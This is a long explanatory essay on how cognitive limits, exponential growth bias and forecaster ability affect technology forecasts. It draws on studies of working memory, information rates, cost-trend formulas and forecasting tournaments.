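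Thirty people is a small sample, but their experience makes it unlikely that they failed because they couldn't read graphs, and they had the relevant figures on display. But the data were invented, which gave them little chance to use what they already knew. An energy analyst, for example, may have seen many homes with solar panels and low grid payments, and could remember them as one familiar kind of customer. The result therefore applies more clearly to new combinations of conditions, which a forecaster is more likely to meet when looking far ahead.

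In the University of Queensland release, Halford warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves something out, and so make the wrong decision. A battery forecaster, for example, might ignore power cuts. This would hardly matter in a country with a reliable grid, but it could ruin the forecast where the power fails every week, and the forecaster might not notice the omission.

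How hard a question is depends on how its factors interact as well as how many there are. If each factor added a fixed number of percentage points to the share of homes with batteries, the forecaster could consider them one at a time and keep a running total, whether there were five or fifty. The limit matters when factors interact strongly, and experiments on graph reading can't show how often that happens in the spread of real technologies.

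The limits of four chunks in working memory and four variables in reasoning may be similar for a reason. *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (Halford, Cowan and Andrews, 2007) proposes that the two limits are related, with working memory limited by the number of items a person can keep active and reasoning by the number of relationships between those items.

### Ten bits per second

A forecaster also has to take in information before reasoning about it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people process information at about 10 bits per second across many activities, while their senses gather it at about a billion bits per second.

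The two neurobiologists, who work at the California Institute of Technology, started with a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. With five characters to a word, this makes 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each new character carries only about 1 bit of information for someone who has read the text before it. The typist's rate is therefore

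2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry about 4.7 bits, and typing ten letters per second would convey about 47 bits per second. But typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, because they can no longer rely on the patterns of English.

Zheng and Meister applied the same approach to memory contests, where finger speed is not the limit. A shuffled pack of 52 cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so memorising one takes in 226 bits. The 2018 record holder studied the pack for 12.74 seconds, which gives about 18 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits is equivalent to about 5 bits per second. Other estimates are higher, including 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Ten bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate.

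Zheng and Meister answered several objections from the many people who find the number hard to believe. One is that some people have photographic memories. The pair replied that such people would easily win memory contests, yet the champions remain near 10 bits per second. One report described a person who memorised images at a rate that would imply about 100 bits per second, but Zheng and Meister noted that no supporting studies had followed. Another objection is that we see a richly detailed scene all at once. They called this an illusion, since vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze and people can report little of what lies outside their attention.

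Zheng and Meister's answer to the objection about unconscious learning is less complete. They calculated that the brains of kittens raised among vertical stripes needed to absorb only about 2 bits to adjust to the narrower range of angles. This shows that one kind of unconscious learning requires little information, but other kinds might require more. They accepted that this was possible in principle but said nobody had convincingly proposed how it would happen.

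The estimate also depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), which discusses brain-computer interfaces, explains that the rate covers only differences that change the outcome of a task. For example, when typing, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not, because the text stays the same.

This makes the rate a poor measure of how well somebody thinks. Suppose the battery forecaster works for eight hours and then gives a probability as a whole percentage. The answer is one of 101 possibilities and carries at most 6.7 bits, or about 0.0002 bits per second of work. A careless forecaster who picks the same percentage in ten seconds has a much higher rate. To learn which of them reasoned better, we would have to compare the accuracy of many forecasts from each.

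People can apparently follow only one line of deliberate thought at a time, which is a more useful finding for forecasting. Zheng and Meister give the example of chess grandmasters, who consider possible moves one after another even though considering them at the same time would be a great advantage. Five factors with two states each have 32 combinations. A forecaster who spent ten minutes on each combination would need more than five hours to go through them once, and would have to write down the early results to remember them at the end.

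### Reading speed and the size of a literature

A forecaster would not have time to read everything published about batteries. According to Zheng and Meister, the eye in normal reading rests on each spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers 7 to 9 letters. This gives 28 to 45 characters per second, or about 340 to 540 words a minute at five characters to a word. That range seems high, because Zheng and Meister also describe 700 words a minute as triple the ordinary rate, which would make the ordinary rate about 230. They note that comprehension suffers at 700 words a minute.

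At 230 words a minute, an 8,000-word paper takes about 35 minutes to read. Someone who did nothing else for 2,000 working hours a year could read about 3,450 papers. That would be just over a third of the annual output of a hypothetical field that publishes 10,000 papers a year, and about 3.5 per cent for a field that publishes 100,000. Few forecasters can read all day. Reading for one hour on each of 250 working days, a forecaster would finish about 430 papers a year, or 4.3 per cent of the smaller field's output.

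Even these shares are probably too high, since reading a paper once is not the same as understanding it. *Spare Capacity*, an essay on the blog Do the Math, estimates that reading a 2,000-word post takes about 12 minutes, or 167 words a minute. It adds that properly absorbing the ideas takes longer, and that developing them took the author far longer.

The share also shrinks as a field grows. If the number of papers published each year rises by 5 per cent annually, it doubles in about 14 years, and a person who reads at the same speed then covers half the share they did before. Arithmetic of this kind would explain both von Neumann's complaint about how little of mathematics one brain could know and Vinge's about insights that people fail to make.

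A forecaster can read abstracts first and then choose the most relevant papers to read in full. At 250 words each, 10,000 abstracts contain 2.5 million words, which a person could read in about 180 hours, or a month or so of work. But an abstract may leave out the detail that matters. A chemist might mention a much cheaper electrolyte only in the methods section of a paper about something else. If a forecaster misses that detail, the error looks like a lack of information, even though the information was public and a faster reader could have found it. Researchers who attribute the error to missing information will underestimate the effect of human limits.

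### What paper, models and colleagues can add

None of these studies links its measure to accuracy on technology forecasts. Miller, Cowan and Halford tested memory and reasoning, and Zheng and Meister compared rates across tasks that were not forecasts. The nearest evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, where researchers have correlated accuracy with scores on intelligence tests. The claim that these capacities limit technology forecasts is an inference, and the main objection is that forecasters seldom work entirely in their heads.

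*Spare Capacity* describes written records as a kind of external, shared brain. A person working on a hard problem can write down each small step, then combine a few of the results and write down what follows, so they need to hold only a few pieces in mind at a time.

On paper, a forecaster can work out even a five-way interaction of the kind that defeated Halford's participants. For example, a fall in the battery price might raise the share of homes with batteries from 5 to 25 per cent among those with hourly electricity prices, but from 2 to 6 per cent among those that pay the same price all day. The increases are 20 and 4 points, and the difference between them, 16 points, measures the two-way interaction. For all five factors, the forecaster can start with 32 figures and subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, then subtract those in pairs to get 8, and so on until one number is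 left, which is the size of the five-way interaction. The 31 subtractions are easy, and the forecaster can use the result in a calculation without being able to picture what it means.

A computer model can do the subtraction for any number of factors, but it needs the 32 figures. If the only evidence comes from 40 countries, each combination has just over one country on average, and some probably have none. Neither a person nor a model can get the missing figures from the data alone. The usual solution is to assume that the most complicated interactions are zero. An overloaded person makes the same sort of simplification, but the model's assumption appears in its equations, where other people can challenge it.

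Colleagues can divide the reading so that each becomes an expert on one factor, but five separate reports on five factors would leave out the interactions. There are ten pairs, ten groups of three, five groups of four and the full set of five, so somebody has to decide which combinations deserve attention and put the answers together. That person has to read or listen to what the others found at ordinary human speed.

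Even with the table and the team, a factor nobody has listed may go unnoticed. Suppose electric cars start to supply power to houses, so that many households no longer need a separate battery. Adding this factor would double the table from 32 rows to 64, which a computer could easily handle, but someone must first see that a fact about cars matters to a question about home batteries. With more people reading, someone is more likely to come across each relevant fact, but the person who reads about the cars may never discuss them with the person who reads about home batteries.

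## How people and formulas extrapolate growth

A forecast can go wrong even when there is only one factor to consider. Suppose 1 per cent of homes have a battery today and the share doubles every year. A forecaster can calculate that the share will be 32 per cent in five years, but someone who answers by feel will probably say much less. This tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage is called exponential growth bias. It matters for technology because the cost and performance of many products change by a roughly constant percentage each year, as in Moore's law.

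### Underestimating compound growth

The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on the bias in 1975. In one task, people considered an index that multiplied by about 2.7 every year, with values of roughly 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for 1970 to 1974. They then estimated its value for 1979 by intuition. At the same rate, it would have reached about 22,000, but 90 per cent of participants gave less than half of that.

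People's answers followed a simple pattern, which Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) describe in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by αe^(βb), where α is 1 or a little more and β is typically below 0.2. For the index above, b is 1, so with α = 1 and β = 0.2 a person would multiply by 1.22 each year instead of 2.7. Starting from 148, they would reach only about 400 by 1979. Showing people more points of the series did not make their extrapolations more accurate.

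People make much smaller errors when they extrapolate falling numbers than rising ones. In the experiment in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, about a quarter of those who saw decreasing series extrapolated them correctly. Someone who underestimates the growth in solar power per dollar might therefore forecast dollars per unit of solar power more accurately, although the two series describe the same change. Most technology forecasts that researchers have scored are about costs, so experiments with rising numbers probably exaggerate the bias in these forecasts.

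One can also reasonably object to calling 22,000 the right answer. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, point out that most or all real exponential growth takes place under some limit, such as the number of animals a habitat can feed. A participant who expected the index to level off was assuming such a limit, which could well exist for most things an index might measure. Savings are a fairer test because compound interest keeps compounding. In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years, and so grossly underestimated how much they would have at retirement.

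### A measure of the bias

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used the bias to explain two common mistakes. People underestimate the interest rate on a loan when they know its other terms, and they underestimate what an investment will be worth. The economists' measure describes the bias with a single number, θ. If a quantity grows at rate i for t years, it multiplies by (1 + i)^t, but a biased person perceives the growth as

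(1 + i)^((1 − θ)t).

A person with θ = 0 estimates growth accurately. If a quantity doubles every year for ten years (i = 1, t = 10), it grows 2¹⁰ = 1,024-fold. A person with θ = 0.3 expects 2⁷ = 128-fold growth, as if growth lasted seven years instead of ten. A researcher can calculate θ from a person's answer with the formula θ = 1 − log(perceived growth)/log(true growth). An answer of 128 gives θ = 1 − 7/10 = 0.3.

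The same θ produces a larger error over longer periods and at faster rates of change. The forecast of the person above is too low by a factor of 8 after ten years and 64 after twenty. But if a cost falls by 10 per cent a year, after ten years it is at 35 per cent of its starting value, and a person with θ = 0.3 would expect 48 per cent. That error is moderate, and many technologies improve more slowly.

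Stango and Zinman found that more biased households borrow more, save less and prefer loans and investments with shorter terms, after accounting for many other household characteristics. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, add that these households had lower net worth but no more long-term debt relative to income. These are correlations, so some unmeasured trait could cause both the bias and the financial differences. More biased households also used financial advice more and benefited more from it, as we would expect if an adviser's calculations can replace a client's intuition.

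Levy and Tasoff tested a representative sample of the US population and paid participants for accurate answers. About a third ignored compounding completely.

This makes θ a usable proxy for one cognitive limit, because the person already knows the rate and the period, and no further information would improve the answer. But θ varies with the task. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments, β corresponds to 1 − θ when α is 1, so a β below 0.2 means a θ above 0.8, much higher than in the doubling example.

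### Attempts to correct the bias

In the second half of March 2020, recorded coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans. In the first, people estimated the number of cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. The study gave participants no case figures, and conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, so part of the error may have come from what people had heard about the virus.

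In the second study, half of the participants first read three sentences warning them that people tend to imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upwards more than the control group's but still fell short of the real curve. Because the control group wasn't told the doubling time, the study doesn't cleanly test whether the warning corrected a bias.

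The third study fixed that problem by telling everyone both the current number of cases and the doubling time. The control group forecast the number 15 days ahead in one step. The other group first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, so that each step was one doubling. This group's final estimates were 173 per cent higher than the control group's, and its members also gave significantly more support to social distancing. Since both groups had the same information, the difference must have come from how they used it.

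*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* found that people underestimated exponential growth less when they saw doubling times instead of daily growth rates. Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. When asked for a number of cases, 83 to 91 per cent of participants thought that other people would answer too low, yet they answered too low themselves.

A logarithmic scale on a graph gives equal space to equal multiples, so 1 to 10 takes up as much room as 10 to 100, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. In an experiment with 521 people, *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that people extend straight lines precisely and with little bias. But readers have to understand the scale. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* reports that both linear and logarithmic scales can mislead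 people when they do not suit the question. Students of the humanities and of formal sciences did about equally well before a short lesson, but the formal science students learned more from it. A simple graphical aid did not help Levy and Tasoff's participants.

The results from March 2020 seem to reflect a bad habit more than a fixed limit of the brain. To double a number five times, a person has to remember only the running total and how many steps remain, which is well within the capacity of working memory. People could do it once somebody prompted them to take the steps. By contrast, few people could calculate growth of 7 per cent over 23 years in their heads, but any calculator removes that limit. It is harder to notice when intuition needs checking. According to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the bias occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics,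 who would have no trouble with the formula if they used it.

### A formula for falling costs

A forecaster can avoid the bias by letting a formula do the extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, proposed a very simple one and worked out how large its errors should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then each year

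y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and it is negative when the cost is falling. The last term, n(t), is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Shocks accumulate in this model. If a shortage of materials raises the cost this year, the model's forecasts for later years stay above the old trend line unless another shock brings them down.

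Nobody knows the true drift, so the forecaster estimates it as the average of the last m yearly changes, written μ̂. The forecast for τ years ahead starts from today's value and adds μ̂ for every year. When the outcome arrives, the error is

actual − forecast = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks.

Variance, the average squared size of an error, shows how the two parts grow:

1. Each future shock has variance K². The shocks are independent, so the variance of their sum is τK².
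2. The estimated drift is an average of m changes that each have variance K², so its own variance is K²/m.
3. The error multiplies the mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². This part contributes τ²K²/m.
4. Past shocks caused the mistake in the drift, and they are independent of future shocks, so the two variances add up to K²(τ + τ²/m).

The uncertain trend and future shocks contribute equally to a forecast's uncertainty when the forecast looks as many years ahead as the forecaster has past changes to learn from. In longer forecasts, the uncertain trend contributes more.

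Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in the price of solar modules, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. The central forecast for ten years ahead is e^(−1), or 37 per cent of the starting price. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33) = 0.29, so the standard deviation is 0.54. This gives about a two-thirds chance that the price ends up between 21 and 63 per cent of its starting level. With only five past changes, the range would be 16 to 84 per cent.

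The first part of the error comes from events that past costs do not reveal, and the second comes from a lack of information, because the record is short. Neither comes from a cognitive limit. The first part isn't quite a predictability ceiling either, because a forecaster who knew about a factory under construction might foresee some of the shocks. Farmer and Lafond expected data on production, research spending and patents to improve on their method.

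Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from past dates with only the data available then and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Their data covered 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene. Using the five most recent yearly changes, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond traced this to shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next, and corrected for them. The correction matters most for unlikely outcomes. With it, they put the chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5 per cent, compared with little more than 1 per cent without it.

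Farmer and Lafond selected the technologies for their hindcasts using information that a real forecaster would not have had. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose costs rose by about 13 per cent a year in their data. The results therefore show how predictable costs are for technologies that did improve, but are weaker evidence of whether a new one will.

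A rival formula, Wright's law, relates cost to the total number of units produced so far instead of to time. When Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six such laws on 62 technologies, Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and when one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's usually was too. Production tends to grow exponentially, so the two laws give nearly the same forecasts for most of the record.

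### Experts and formulas on energy costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared formulas of this kind with human experts. In an expert elicitation, researchers interview or survey specialists and ask for a best estimate and a range of possible values. They collected elicitations carried out between 2007 and 2016 and generated forecasts as of past dates using four methods, each based on either Wright's law or Moore's law. They could compare both kinds of forecast with actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies, at most ten years ahead.

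Each forecast had a range from its 5th to its 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome nine times in ten if the forecaster is well calibrated. The formulas' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. The formulas' middle estimates were also closer to the outcome for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. But both methods overestimated costs for five of the six.

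The formulas do not suffer from exponential growth bias, so that bias can't fully explain why the experts were too pessimistic. Meng and colleagues thought the likely cause was structural change in the energy sector, as widespread policies and social and market forces pushed costs down faster than before. Formulas fitted to earlier years could not capture this change. The experts might have anticipated it, since they could consider policy and unpublished developments, but they still did worse than the formulas.

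Part of the extra error came from overconfidence, because the experts' ranges were too narrow. Social pressure may have added to it. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80 per cent fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. Exponential growth bias may also have contributed, but Meng's comparison didn't measure the experts' θ. The six technologies were subject to many of the same policies over the same period, so they provide less evidence than six independent cases would.

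Later work has found errors in the same direction. Experts surveyed in 2020 expected wind power costs to fall by 37 to 49 per cent by 2050. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* attributes the new, lower forecasts partly to cost reductions in the five years before the survey. In *Clean technology cost projections*, Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025) compiled projections from 114 studies and wrote that many remain too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. Many forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In contrast, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, according to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite. Experts on nuclear power expected too much progress, so a general tendency to underestimate change cannot explain every error.

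### Continuing an exponential past its end

A formula can make the opposite mistake. If 1 per cent of homes have a battery and the share doubles every year, it reaches 64 per cent after six years and an impossible 128 per cent after seven. Many technologies spread along an S-shaped logistic curve instead. Such a curve results if the odds (the number of homes with a battery divided by the number without one) double every year. The table compares this curve with simple doubling, and with the guess of a person who expects simple doubling but has a θ of 0.3.

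| Years from now | Simple doubling | Logistic curve | Guess with θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 7.5% | 4% |
| 5 | 32% | 24% | 11% |
| 7 | 128% | 56% | 30% |

For the first three years, the first two columns are so close that ordinary noise would hide the difference. By the seventh year, the biased guess is nearer to the logistic curve than the exponential formula is. The person's two mistakes partly cancel out, so anyone who checked only that year would think them a good forecaster.

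The epidemic had a similar limit. The United States had about 200,000 recorded cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, they would have reached 6.4 million after 15 days and exceeded the country's population after 33. Participants who took Lammers's intermediate steps calculated the consequences of the current rate better than the control group did, but their calculations couldn't show whether that rate would last.

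Costs have no such ceiling, but they can reach a floor. Gambhir (2021) lists shortages of materials and fundamental limits on efficiency or performance among the reasons a cost might stop falling. Solar prices rose slightly in early 2021 when polysilicon, the material most panels are made from, became much more expensive. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but at longer horizons costs tended to fall a little more slowly than the formula predicted. The evidence for this is weaker because they had fewer technologies to test at those horizons.

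Extrapolating how much of a technology people will use seems riskier than extrapolating its cost. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy's growth simply continued, it would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Electricity from all sources supplies only about 20 per cent of the energy people use, and solar power still provided a small part of that electricity in 2025. Farmer and Lafond did not present this as a tested forecast, and wrote that they hoped to develop a method for production like the one they had for costs.

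People also have to use judgement to choose the formula. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the equipment that makes hydrogen from water, found that equally defensible models can give very different cost projections even when they assume the same rate of learning. The models differ, for instance, in whether they assume that a factory in one region benefits from experience gained in another. A computer can calculate every version without error, but a forecaster has to choose between them, usually before there is enough data to show which one fits the technology.

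## What differences between forecasters reveal

If mental capacity limits foresight, people with greater mental ability should forecast better than others on the same questions. Researchers have tested this mainly in tournaments, where many people forecast the same events and the organisers score every forecast. The organisers also record how much people know and how hard they work, so researchers can compare the effect of ability with the effects of information and effort.

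### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five teams gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Most questions were about events between a month and a year away, as Kokotajlo explains in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019).

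Mellers and colleagues analysed 743 volunteers who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 forecasts. All had a bachelor's degree or higher and had taken about two hours of tests beforehand. Over the two years they received 199 questions chosen by IARPA, including whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012 and who would win Taiwan's presidential election. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average and at most 418. Participants chose which ones to answer and could revise a forecast until the question closed. The organisers paid them a fixed sum each year, regardless of accuracy.

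The average Brier score was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, while someone who always gave every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53. Because people could pick easy questions, Mellers and colleagues compared each score with the scores of other people who answered the same question.

After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far. The two groups' accuracy still differed by slightly more than half a standard deviation on the remaining 174 questions. Kokotajlo cites a similar result from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. Luck can't explain this persistence, so the sceptics who thought world politics radically unpredictable were wrong, at least about events a few months away.

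*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that the project ranked its forecasters at the end of each season by their accuracy over more than 100 questions. The top 2 per cent became superforecasters and worked together in elite teams the following year. About 70 per cent of them kept their status from one year to the next. Over the whole tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

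That comparison measures skill in units of time, which are the units needed for a claim about the limits of foresight. On these questions, being a superforecaster added at least 200 days to the forecast horizon. Better brains don't account for all of that, because superforecasters shared their findings with each other and some of them worked very hard. One told Kokotajlo that he spent perhaps fifteen minutes a day making forecasts and several hours reading news and listening to podcasts.

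### Ability, knowledge and effort

The tests participants took before the tournament included a short form of Raven's matrices, a standard measure of fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In it, people work out what completes a visual pattern. Another test contained questions whose obvious answer was wrong, and two true-or-false quizzes covered current affairs. Participants also rated their own open-mindedness, including their willingness to consider evidence against their beliefs.

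The table gives the size of each measure's correlation with accuracy in Mellers's data. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in accuracy that the measure accounts for.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| How often the person updated forecasts | 0.49 | 24% |
| Deliberation time before forecasting | 0.30 | 9% |
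| Working in a team | 0.30 | 9% |
| Fluid intelligence (combined tests) | 0.22 | 5% |
| Political knowledge (both quizzes) | 0.22 | 5% |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 | 3% |
| Active open-mindedness | 0.10 | 1% |

More intelligent people made slightly better forecasts, and general knowledge didn't fully explain the difference. Scores on Raven's matrices had almost no correlation with scores on the political quizzes (0.05 and 0.08), and intelligence and knowledge each predicted accuracy when the researchers included both in one model. But the quizzes didn't measure what people had read about a particular question, so more intelligent people may still have had better information when they made their forecasts.

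Updating has the highest correlation partly because people who return to a question later have new information. When Mellers and colleagues used only each person's first forecast on each question, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong. More intelligent people also updated more often, which explained part of their advantage.

The best weighted combination of all these measures had a correlation (the multiple correlation) of 0.64 with people's accuracy, which corresponds to about 41 per cent of the variance in accuracy. This figure reflects more than ability. Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness alone gave 0.31, or about 10 per cent of the variance, while updating and deliberation time alone gave 0.54. The researchers added that all these correlations would be smaller on new data.

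Tetlock has written that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim and for a definition of this commitment, but found neither.

The correlation between intelligence, as measured by Raven's matrices, and accuracy also fell during the tournament, from 0.22 for the first 50 questions to 0.10 for the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had predicted that it would fall if practice could make up for differences in ability. If a fixed mental capacity had been the main obstacle, the more intelligent forecasters should have kept their advantage. The decline is only suggestive, though, because the later questions may have been ones where intelligence helped less.

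### Why volunteers understate the effect of ability

People who volunteer for forecasting tournaments are not typical of the population. Mellers's participants averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the test whose questions have obvious but wrong answers, close to the average of 2.18 for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Between 86 and 93 per cent of them answered each of three numeracy questions correctly, so those questions could hardly distinguish between participants.

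A correlation shrinks when the people in a sample differ less than the people in the population, a problem called restriction of range. If everyone in a forecasting tournament had the same intelligence, the correlation between intelligence and accuracy couldn't be measured there, however much intelligence mattered elsewhere.

Researchers can correct for this if they know how much narrower the sample is. Suppose the correlation between ability and accuracy is 0.20 in the sample, and the standard deviation of ability is 1.5 times as large in the population:

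1. Set the variance of accuracy in the sample at 1. Ability accounts for 0.20² = 0.04 of it, and everything else accounts for 0.96.
2. In the population, the variance of ability is 1.5² = 2.25 times as large, so ability contributes 0.04 × 2.25 = 0.09. Everything else still contributes 0.96.
3. The total variance in the population is 0.09 + 0.96 = 1.05, and ability's share is 0.09/1.05 = 0.086.
4. The corrected correlation is the square root of 0.086, which is about 0.29.

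The same correction would raise Mellers's 0.22 for intelligence to 0.32, or about 10 per cent of the variance instead of 5. The figure of 1.5 is only an illustration, and the method assumes that a given difference in ability has the same effect on accuracy at every level, which may be false. If extra ability helps weak forecasters more than strong ones, the correction is too small for the population as a whole and is little guide to accuracy above the top of the human range.

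Imprecise tests shrink correlations too. Someone who takes a short test on a bad day gets a score that doesn't reflect their ability. The short form of Raven's matrices had a reliability of 0.71, where 1 would mean no random error, and the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.88. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For Raven's matrices this gives 0.23/√(0.71 × 0.88) = 0.29, before any correction for range.

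### Stronger correlations outside the tournament

Researchers have since found much higher correlations with longer sets of tests and less selective samples. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which people took about 103 minutes of cognitive tests. In the first, 170 people recruited through Facebook also forecast 15 quantities on topics such as economics and popular entertainment. Their test performance correlated at 0.71 with their forecasting accuracy. In the second, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was about 0.67, which means that test performance accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in accuracy.

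Restriction of range can't account for such a large gap. For the correlation of 0.23 that Mellers's team found for Raven's matrices to become 0.67, the standard deviation of scores in the population would have to be 3.8 times the sample's 2.43 points, or more than 9 points. The test has only 12 points, so its standard deviation can't exceed 6.

The two projects differed in other ways that probably matter more. Merkle's participants took many more tests, so random errors in individual scores were more likely to cancel out. They also all received the same questions, and they forecast numbers, which made the task more like the number puzzles and probability problems in the tests. Some of the 0.67 could also reflect effort, since someone who rushes through a survey is likely to do badly on both the tests and the forecasts.

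The most useful tests were often the simplest. One measured denominator neglect, the tendency to think that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because nine is more than one. It took only two or three minutes, and when Merkle and colleagues placed it first in a simulated sequence of tests, its scores correlated above 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. Raven's matrices and a task on updating beliefs were also informative, but took about 11 and 6 minutes respectively. A 17-minute selection of quick tests gave a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.70 for a simple average of the whole set.

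Tasks on updating beliefs typically involve problems like this one. A bag contains either 70 per cent red chips and 30 per cent blue, or the reverse, and both are equally likely. Someone draws four chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets three reds and one blue. Each red multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by 7/3, and each blue divides them by 7/3. The final odds are therefore (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84 per cent that the bag is mostly red.

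The problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so it is a better test of reasoning than a question about North Korea. But a wrong answer does not show that the problem is beyond a person's capacity, because many people who can't solve it by intuition could learn the rule and do the calculation on paper.

These studies are part of a project that produced a one-hour test of forecasting ability. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, scores on the test explain 75 per cent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy (a correlation of about 0.87). Sensitivity to base rates (how often something happens in general) and Bayesian reasoning, which the chips problem requires, predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for traditional measures of general intelligence. The top 20 per cent of test-takers forecast about as accurately as previously identified superforecasters.

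The test includes real forecasting questions as well as cognitive tasks, so the 75 per cent doesn't measure how much mental capacity matters. People who forecast well on one set of questions tend to do well on another for many reasons, including habit and effort. The test also doesn't identify the best forecasters perfectly, since a third of superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile. Merkle's cognitive tests gave more information about people of low ability than about people of high ability, so the strong correlations may depend heavily on separating poor forecasters from adequate ones.

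People's expectations about their own lives provide evidence from a broader population. In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), the economist Chris Dawson compared survey estimates by people over 50 in England of their chances of living to a given age with the probabilities in official life tables. People in the bottom 2.5 per cent for IQ made errors more than twice as large as people in the top 2.5 per cent. Dawson also used genetic variants associated with intelligence to argue that higher IQ causes people's expectations to be more accurate.

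These forecasts can reach a decade or more ahead, much further than those in the tournaments. But Dawson scored them against a statistical estimate rather than each person's actual lifespan. His study therefore tests whether people know and can apply present survival rates, not whether they can foresee medical advances that would change them.

### What a track record adds

Once a forecaster has enough past results, those results predict future accuracy better than tests of ability do. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) covers two seasons of a later IARPA tournament. The first season had 326 volunteers and 188 questions, which stayed open for an average of 68 days. The second had 547 people paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online work, and 398 questions, open for an average of 87 days.

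Once 20 questions had resolved, forecasters' past performance was more informative about their accuracy than their personal traits were. Before anyone had a track record, the researchers could predict accuracy only from intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge, overconfidence, age, sex and education. Together these traits accounted for 14 per cent of the differences between forecasters in the first season, and a shorter set of measures accounted for 11 per cent in the second. A model that also included past performance accounted for 57 per cent of the differences in accuracy on later questions after 80 questions had resolved in the first season, and 53 per cent after 200 in the second.

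Himmelstein and colleagues had to account for timing when they estimated skill from past results. Most questions get easier as their deadline approaches, so a person who forecasts late will look better than an equally skilled person who forecasts early. Their best method estimated each question's difficulty, how that difficulty fell over time, and how well the question distinguished good forecasters from bad ones.

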